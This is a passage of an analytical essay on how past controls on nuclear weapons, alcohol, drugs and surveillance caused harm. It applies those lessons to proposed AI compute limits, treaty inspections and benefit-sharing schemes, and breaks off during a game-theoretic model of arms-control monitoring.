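# How past efforts to control dangerous technologies and substances caused harm, and what this implies for controls on AI

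## What control regimes are, and how to tell which harms they caused

Governments have often tried to contain a danger by restricting the technology, substance or people behind it. They have limited who may build nuclear weapons, sent inspectors into a defeated country, outlawed whisky and heroin, and collected telephone records to find terrorists. Each effort reduced some danger, or aimed to, and each also did damage. Legislators and research groups now propose strict limits on advanced artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether a measure that contains one grave danger can create another, and how anyone would know.

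A control regime is a system meant to keep a danger from arising or spreading. It has four parts: a rule (no new state may build a nuclear bomb), monitoring to see who follows it, a penalty for breaking it, and a body that decides what the rule covers and who has broken it. The deciding body is easy to overlook, but the same rule can do very different harm depending on whether a court, a police chief or a rival government applies it.

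### Five regimes from the past

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring such weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material. According to the notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty that borrows from the NPT, observers generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving.

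In 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme. A trade embargo stayed in place while inspectors checked whether it had complied. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded on the grounds that Iraq still had such weapons. Their own investigators then found no militarily significant stockpiles.

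From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink, but not drinking it. Modern drug prohibition has no such clear start and end dates. Its main legal basis is a 1961 UN convention, under which nearly every country restricts drugs such as heroin and cocaine to medical and scientific use and punishes supplying them for any other purpose, often with long prison terms.

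After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress and the president gave US intelligence agencies and the FBI much wider powers to collect communications. The National Security Agency gathered records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and Congress voted to end it in 2015.

These cases are famous partly because they did harm, so they cannot show how often control regimes in general do.

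### Attributing a harm to a control

Some harms that occur under a control regime have other causes. Iraqis in the 1990s lived with the embargo, the damage from a war, and a government that decided who got what. Blaming the embargo for a death means claiming that the person would have lived without it, other things equal. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers compare the place under control with a similar place without the control, or with the same place just before it. Such comparisons are possible for alcohol because American states banned it at different dates. They are much harder for a treaty that almost every country has joined, where the best evidence is often a chain of documented steps from the control to the harm.

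Even when a control clearly caused harm, it may not have been a mistake. Its gross harm is the total damage it does, and its net effect is the harm it prevents minus that damage, compared with the most likely alternative.

Harms also differ in where in the regime they start. Some come from the rule itself and would occur even if everyone obeyed, as when a drug law keeps morphine from a patient in pain. Enforcement causes harm when police shoot someone in a raid, or when an embargo cuts off a hospital's supplies. Evasion causes harm when a drinker goes blind from bootleg liquor. Officials can also abuse the powers a regime creates, for example by using a terrorism database to look up a former wife. A wider form of this problem is purpose creep, the use of powers or data for aims other than the one that justified them, which can be legal.

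Sorting harms by cause matters because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. An exemption for hospitals may fix a harm caused by the rule itself but do nothing about bootleggers. Heavier policing may reduce evasion but increase the harm from enforcement. Some harms have two causes. When a smuggler and a policeman kill each other, both evasion and enforcement contributed, and a careful count includes each death only once.

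Suppose, using invented numbers, that a farm pesticide kills 1,000 people a year and a government bans it. Deaths from the original product fall to 300, so the ban prevents 700. But farmers who obey the ban switch to a legal chemical that is harder to handle, and 80 of them die. Police kill 20 people in raids. Smugglers sell an adulterated version that kills 150 people who would have survived the original. A provincial governor uses the pesticide inspectors to lock up opponents, and 10 die in custody. The gross harm is 80 + 20 + 150 + 10 = 260 deaths a year, but the ban still saves a net 440 lives a year.

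Suppose now that without the ban, the government would have licensed the pesticide to trained users, and 450 people a year would have died under licensing, counting its side effects. Total deaths under the ban are still 300 + 260 = 560 a year, which is 110 more than under licensing. Much of the argument over real controls is about which alternative was likely.

The benefits of AI controls are even harder to estimate, because the main one is a lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A control that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, enough to justify a great deal of harm. But nobody has measured such a reduction, and a control can also raise the risk, for instance by provoking a war between nuclear powers. People who agree on every harm a control would do can still disagree about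 its net effect because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

### The AI controls at issue in late 2026

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips in data centres. This computing power, or compute, is easier to find and count than software, so most controls start with the chips.

US export controls on chips are already in force, while the other AI regimes at issue are still proposals. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The controls cover sales and shipments, which officials check through licence applications, company records and inspections of buyers. The US government decides alone what to restrict, and its decisions change. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell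 its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The controls do not limit what an American company may train in the United States, and smugglers get some chips past them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants something much stricter. Its researchers hold that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement between the United States and China, which other states could join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, signatories would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations and forbid any above 10^24. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10^23. By one estimate from 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4,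 with more than 10^25 operations each, over ten times the 10^24 limit.

The draft would also require owners to move any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* gives each chip's speed as 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 16 chips running continuously would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. Small clusters outside the monitored facilities are therefore poorly suited to forbidden training, but they could do reportable training that only their owners would know about.

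MIRI's draft covers chips, the factories that make them and certain kinds of research. Signatories could request short-notice inspections of covered facilities, and whistleblowers would get protected channels. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent and approve those inspections. It would also oversee a Coalition Technical Body that tracks chips, reviews training runs and can pause them. Reportable runs would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Signatories could impose sanctions on anyone credibly trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks against them.

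*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* sets nearly the same thresholds, but its politics are quite different. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member council (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states) would decide most matters by majority. It would also treat unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Both drafts take many of their mechanisms from nuclear and chemical arms control. MIRI modelled its draft's opening article on the NPT's and cites the IAEA's cameras and sensors as a precedent for monitoring data centres. This borrowing is a good reason to ask which harms the same mechanisms might cause when applied to AI.

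In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Compute keeps growing, but the governments hold back progress in algorithms, the methods that let a developer get more from the same chips. Plan A relies heavily on openness. Developers must make the ideas themselves "totally transparent to the public" so that outsiders can watch, though the two governments still make the decisions. The scenario also contains a stricter option, Plan S, which one author has written "might even be better".

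Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar used a lower threshold, which a system could meet by matching people across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules.

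That department would make the decisions. Companies would need a charter from it. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar also want it to monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. A deal with China looked no closer that week, when President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

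The broadest part of the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points to the first trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use. This reading of the text seems right, although a court might interpret "automate" more narrowly. Because the ban covers possession, it could also apply to someone who had only downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In November Casar spoke of a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better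 AI.

### Why broad controls need wide monitoring or concentrated power

These proposals are broad because the catastrophe they are meant to prevent could come from several sources: a very large training run, a cheaper method that needs few chips, a data centre in a country outside the agreement, or a stolen copy of a finished model. A regime that stops only the large training runs leaves the other sources unchecked. MIRI says of its own limits that a fixed ceiling protects less each year, because better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed to build something dangerous.

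Chips are easier to monitor than research because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Research has no comparable bottleneck, since two people can share an idea in conversation. MIRI's draft would restrict work on more efficient chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that sharply reduce the compute required. Each signatory would need a domestic agency to enforce those restrictions, and the agency would have to find out what researchers are working on. One precedent MIRI cites is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

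Power also concentrates, for a related reason, because technical rules go out of date and somebody needs authority to change them quickly. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the Coalition Technical Body could change key thresholds alone for up to thirty days. Somebody also has to grant exceptions, for medical systems or safety research, and whoever grants them has a say in who holds the most capable AI. The details of the body's tests of new models would stay secret by default. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would go further and bar states that did not join from owning or operating AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

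Readers of Plan A argued about this trade-off when the AI Futures Project announced it. One wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, because otherwise somebody would probably find and publish an algorithm powerful enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors answered that such limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if secrecy meant only American and Chinese officials knew of an extremely efficient method, each government could run it covertly, and neither could be sure that the other was holding back. Neither side had evidence to settle the matter. A narrow control such as the chip export rules avoids most of this difficulty, but only by not addressing most of the routes to catastrophe.

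### Testing whether a harm carries over

A historical harm carries over to AI if the same causal steps would produce it there. To test this, we can list the steps that led to the historical harm and check whether each would also occur under the AI control. This is more reliable than judging by resemblance, because two prohibitions can look alike but work differently.

Prohibition led to gang violence through several steps. People still wanted alcohol after the law removed the legal sellers, and hidden producers could make it with simple equipment and sell it at a large profit. They could not take their disputes to court, so some of them used guns. Demand for powerful AI would very likely survive a ban, and the ban would remove legal sellers. Hidden production is more doubtful, because nobody can make an advanced chip with simple equipment, though anyone who has a model file can copy it. The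 history of bootlegging is not enough to show whether people dealing in smuggled chips or copied models would shoot one another. If any of these steps fails for AI, a ban would not lead to violence in this way, but it might still do so in another.

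## Unequal obligations in the nuclear treaty, and technology given in return for restraint

Under the NPT, most members agree to forgo nuclear weapons, which five members keep, and are promised civilian nuclear technology in return. Critics argue that the unequal obligations breed resentment that weakens the treaty, and that the promised technology has helped some states move towards building nuclear weapons. Proposals for AI agreements often also combine unequal obligations with promises of technology, offering chips instead of reactors.

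### Who owes what under the treaty

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and China. A country that first tested a device after that date cannot qualify.

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state make them. Article II bars the other members from receiving nuclear weapons, making them or seeking help in making them. Neither article limits the arsenals of the five.

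Article III requires every non-nuclear member to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its territory. Safeguards are the declarations, inspections and measurements the IAEA uses to check that this material stays in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. It does not exclude enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that splits easily, or reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either process can produce material for a power station or a bomb. Robichaud (2023), in the magazine Asterisk, points out that a state can therefore come just short of having a weapon without breaking any rule.

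Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race, but it sets no deadline. Compliance with the treaty is also checked unequally. The Loop's *Nuclear future* notes that inspectors monitor non-proliferation extensively but no international body monitors disarmament, so a nuclear-weapon state can severely violate Article VI without consequences. The five nuclear-weapon states can also block any amendment to the treaty.

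Diplomats often describe these articles as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for disarmament and technology. Historians writing for H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and had no noble goal in doing so. If they are right, the non-nuclear states have been waiting for the superpowers to keep a promise that never mattered as much to the superpowers as it did to them.

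### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

The best-known statement of the grievance came from India, which was outside the treaty. A few months after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in Foreign Affairs. Singh argued that the five nuclear states recognised by the treaty had made their privilege permanent in 1995, when members extended it indefinitely. If nuclear deterrence kept the peace in the West, he asked, why would it not work for India? He wanted either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone. His argument has merit, but resentment of the treaty probably does not explain why India built a bomb. India's interest in one grew sharply after China's first test in 1964, four years before the treaty was signed.

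Since 1992, the exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. In September 2008, ten years after Singh's article, the group exempted India at the urging of the United States. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection but not its military ones, so it got access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. Countries that had renounced the bomb and accepted full inspection to get the same trade could reasonably ask what they had gained from their restraint.

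Some of the discontented states responded with a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members alike. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt this Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters are mostly low- and middle-income countries, and almost none of them have access to the material for a bomb, according to Rethink Priorities' *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*. Most of them therefore gave up little by making a stricter promise in protest.

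### Three review conferences without agreement

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Decisions require consensus, so any one government can block a final document. The last three conferences all ended without one, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) explains why. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a dispute over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

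The 2026 conference broke down mainly over Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites, and the US delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. After four weeks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put forward the eight-page text. He then asked for agreement on a few changes to the review procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked those too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

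None of these disputes was directly about the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. The 2015 dispute came closest, since Arab states wanted the Middle Eastern zone largely because of Israel's nuclear weapons.

But a quieter fight in 2026 was over those privileges. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to weaken the passages on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including criticism of arsenal modernisation, a pledge against using nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess the weapons indefinitely. The final draft asked the five only for "constructive dialogue". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals,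 had expired three months earlier with nothing to replace it.

Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, charges that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. The charge is hard to dispute for 2026, when no two of them were negotiating any limits, but it is less fair to the longer record. The United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, by Robichaud's count, and the world has about 12,000 today.

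### Whether inequality has led members to cheat

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the five nuclear-weapon states after the conference that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their commitments if the five neglected their own. *Three Strikes* (2026), from NTI, a Washington nuclear security nonprofit, similarly argues that confidence in the treaty erodes when the bargain looks one-sided. This is plausible, but the record so far supports it only weakly.

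Resentment of the nuclear powers does not seem to lead to cheating, even among their loudest critics. After the 2026 conference, Ireland criticised the nuclear powers on behalf of itself, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. None of the six has a known weapons programme. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa once pursued the bomb, but only before joining the treaty, and South Africa dismantled the six warheads it had built. The members that investigators caught breaking their obligations, such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea, had enemies and ambitions that explain their conduct without any resentment over Article VI.

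The number of nuclear states also stayed far below what informed people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, and after India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten with both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since, and nine states have them now. NTI credits the treaty and the arrangements around it. Robichaud, who compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, gives much of the credit to those arrangements: American and Soviet protection for allies that stayed non-nuclear, tighter export rules after 1974, sanctions, and a growing sense that respectable countries do not build the bomb.

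The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states choose whether to join. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by renouncing them, so members might stay non-nuclear even if the treaty had no effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by using each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general readiness to make such commitments. After adjusting for that readiness, they found that NPT members were significantly less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

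This is better evidence than a simple count of nuclear states, but it has limits. A general readiness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to whether a government wants a bomb. Fewer than two dozen countries have ever pursued one, so a few cases strongly affect the results, and by the end of the 1990s hardly any states remained outside the treaty for comparison. Earlier quantitative studies had produced varying results. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines whether statistics can identify the effect at all. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, also from CSIS, offers simpler evidence in the treaty's favour, which is that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

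Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the effect of an unequal treaty. Nobody can compare it with an equal one, because neither superpower would have disarmed in 1968. The likely alternative was no treaty, and compared with that, the inequality seems worth accepting, at least so far.

Resentment over Article VI has made the treaty harder to fix, although there is no known case of it leading a state to build a bomb. After the Gulf War showed that inspectors had missed a secret Iraqi programme, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more data and quicker access. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have accepted it. Brazil has not, and its 2008 defence strategy tied any further restrictions to progress on disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states.

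### Reactors as payment for restraint

The offer of technology came before the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed spreading the civilian benefits of nuclear energy under international supervision in his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States and others then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully.

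Trading technology for a promise of restraint went wrong in India. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA had no right to inspect it. The reactor turned some of its uranium into plutonium, which Indian engineers extracted at their own plant. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with that plutonium. The government called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive" and so claimed to have kept its promise.

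Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that India was part of a pattern. Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that states receiving such help were more likely than others to seek the bomb, especially if they also faced military threats, and more likely to succeed. Civilian help trains scientists and provides equipment, which lowers the cost of a weapons programme and makes one more feasible for a government that later feels threatened. Even training or a research reactor raised the odds in Fuhrmann's analysis, which concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

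These results do not establish that civilian nuclear aid leads governments to seek weapons. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign a civilian agreement first, so the plan for a weapon may lead to the aid. Suppliers also choose their customers. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same data and found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guides the choice. Suppliers mostly used nuclear aid to strengthen allies and to befriend their enemies' enemies. Some of those customers were in dangerous regions and might have wanted a bomb anyway.

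Four specialists replied to *Spreading Temptation* in the same journal, and *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) collects their replies with Fuhrmann's response. Kroenig's own research attributes the danger to a narrower category he calls sensitive assistance, which covers enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving technical help from the IAEA with the fuel cycle, the chain of processes that includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to have weapons programmes. This result is uncomfortable for the IAEA, which polices the treaty, though states that want a bomb would also be especially likely to ask for that kind of help.

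The fullest counterargument is Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller accepts that a power reactor makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also draws scrutiny from foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies, and gives its owner something to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that buys its fuel abroad and is caught building a bomb may lose the fuel supply for its power stations, and with it electricity. States that wanted to avoid this pressure often did without power reactors, as Israel, Iraq and North Korea did.

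To test the idea, Miller compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000:

| Countries compared | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

The lower pair of figures is less alarming than it looks because it rests on few cases. The 0.51% comes from four programmes, including Iran's, which began while work on the country's only power reactor was suspended. After Miller allowed for industrial capacity and income, countries with reactors had about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that chance could easily produce. An industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Among the states that pursued a bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme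 got one, compared with three of the eight without. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, which is arguable, the gap widens to 50% against under 30%.

Miller had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect, as he acknowledges. He also excluded research reactors because he was studying nuclear power, but the plutonium for India's test came from a research reactor. Miller and Fuhrmann contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including those of more than twenty countries that signed up for nuclear power but never began building a reactor.

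The evidence that nuclear assistance spreads the bomb is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing technology, weaker for training and research reactors, and weakest for power stations that run on imported fuel. Miller thinks the link for power stations is weak partly because governments feared they would spread the bomb and acted to prevent it. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly stopped sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them. After 1978 it supplied only countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. So the harm came mostly from technology supplied early and on loose terms.

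### The Baruch Plan as a warning for AI

An earlier plan for nuclear control failed before any country received anything in return for restraint. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's timetable it would have had to halt its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had an arsenal, and even after the Americans gave up their bombs, only they would have had experience of building them.

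*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in this history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, add other causes of the plan's failure: the coming Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer plan might well have failed too. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet diplomat who later became foreign minister, wrote some forty years afterwards that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. The plan's failure is decent evidence that a rival will refuse a deal that keeps it behind, but much weaker evidence that the same rival would have accepted an equal one.

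A cap on AI training could preserve a lead in the same way. If countries agreed to stop large training runs but kept using their existing models, those with the best models would keep their lead, and the others could not catch up by training their own. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt the leading AI powers have any such shared understanding yet.

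### Which AI proposals would repeat the inequality

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an AI export rule that divided the world into three groups. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia stayed cut off, and most other countries would have had their purchases limited (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule days before companies had to comply. Like the NPT, the rule placed unequal limits on countries, but it had no equivalent of Article VI because the United States promised no restraint of its own.

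*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. Any country could qualify in principle, but the paper also suggests that a project led by the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs. If both happened, a certified country outside the project would be in roughly the same position as a non-nuclear member of the NPT today. It would be inspected and supplied with technology, but kept out of the leading group.

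O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took Eisenhower's speech as a model and tried to avoid its mistakes. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and together keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Every member would have the same duty to regulate, which improves on the NPT, but members would have unequal power to enforce it. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could expel a country and cut off its chips, while nobody could easily do the same to them. O'Keefe responds that formal procedures could check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, and that the countries receiving benefits should take the lead in deciding what those benefits are.

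O'Keefe also concedes that states may find it harder to regulate AI development by their own governments than by private companies. Article VI has a very similar weakness, because the powers that lead the regime are the hardest to hold to its obligations.

MIRI's draft agreement deals with this weakness better than the others. The United States and China would stop first, under the same training limits as everyone else and with each other's inspectors present. Countries outside the agreement would fare worse than those outside the NPT, because members would deny them chips and chip-making equipment, ban imports of their AI services, and disrupt or sabotage their prohibited research. A country can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but one leaving MIRI's agreement would have to spend twelve months helping to disable its own large chip clusters and dangerous AI assets. The remaining members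 could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence.

MIRI replies that one reckless project anywhere could undo everyone else's caution, so the coalition cannot wait for every country's consent. Anyone who accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger will find this persuasive. MIRI also cites North Korea and Iran as good historical examples of how to treat countries that defy such a norm. North Korea is an awkward choice because it has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

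Inequality has had a mild effect on the NPT, but it may have a stronger one on an AI agreement because countries would have more to resent. Most governments had little use for a nuclear weapon, so renouncing one mainly hurt their pride. Nearly every government wants capable AI for its economy, hospitals and army. A country shut out of it would lose those benefits every year, and would have a stronger motive to stay outside the agreement, buy smuggled chips or help a rival supplier grow.

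### What a country could keep after breaking its promise

Benefit-sharing is meant to reduce that resentment, but it may spread the capability instead. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and the models' weights (their trained parameters). The possible benefits O'Keefe lists include subsidised access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash.

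The nuclear record suggests judging a benefit by how much of it the recipient could keep after breaking its promise. Access to a model that runs in another country's data centre resembles imported reactor fuel because the supplier can cut it off, and model access can be cut off in minutes. Model weights are closer to a bomb design because nobody can take them back. Chips in the recipient's own territory fall in between, since they need no refuelling but do wear out and become obsolete. MIRI counts on this to shrink the stock of chips outside its proposed coalition.

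MIRI proposes rewarding members with supervised computing power to use for socially useful work, and giving poorer countries technical help. Supervision deals with secret cheating but does less against a government that expels the inspectors. Suppose such a government seized a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips that had been its reward for joining. At the chips' rated speed, the cluster would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in 28 hours. Developers usually achieve about a third of that speed, at which it would take three or four days. At that slower speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take most of a year, leaving time for sanctions or an attack. A coalition could therefore limit the damage by keeping each member's cluster small, but this would also reduce the reward for joining.

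Plan A would offer other countries shares of compute and have developers publish their algorithms. The compute shares raise the same question as MIRI's clusters, which is whether recipients would hold the chips or only the right to use them. Publishing the algorithms would remove one source of inequality, because everyone would get them, including those outside the agreement. Plan A defends this openness on the grounds that the public needs it to judge AI risks, but no one can withdraw an algorithm once it is published. The offer is safe only while dangerous training still needs more chips than an outsider can hide.

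Reducing one of the two harms can worsen the other. The benefits that best guard against defection are those a supplier can switch off, but a country that depends on them has less reason to feel like an equal. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South already think the IAEA delivered less than it promised, and that China may offer technology on easier terms. A coalition that offered only remote access would have to persuade recipient governments that the United States, or the United States and China together, would never cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

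## Inspections that expose the inspected state

Countries that give up a dangerous technology usually want proof that their rivals have given it up too. But an inspection thorough enough to prove this may also reveal to a rival where to aim a missile, whom to recruit or what to copy. A government may therefore refuse inspections even when it is keeping its promise, and its refusal looks much like cheating to other countries. MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A both rely on inspecting data centres, so both would have to deal with this problem.

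### When no level of inspection is acceptable

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the problem mathematically. State A wants to stop state B from acquiring a weapon. In each round, A either acts against B or offers terms for settling their disputes. Acting could mean an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up, all of which use up resources. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. After accepting, B can still work on the weapon in secret. A round of secret work uses up some of B's resources and may produce the weapon. If it doesn't, A may notice the attempt, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring.

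A deal has to pass two tests. The first is the transparency requirement: A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B will not try it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. G is what B would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. S is the value the two states save by avoiding conflict, which is also the most A could pay B for complying. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

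Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disputed issues are worth 100. Without a deal, A gets 70, B gets 20, and conflict destroys the other 10. The weapon would raise B's share from 20 to 80. A round of secret work uses up 1 and succeeds one time in ten, so cheating gains B 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 on average. B's reward for complying, which it loses if caught, is at most 10, so A needs at least a 50% chance of finding out. A always finds out about a finished weapon, because B will reveal it to get better terms. That covers 10% of attempts, so A must also detect 44% of the other 90% to reach 50% overall. If satellites and spies can detect only 20% of those, a deal is possible only if B admits inspectors.

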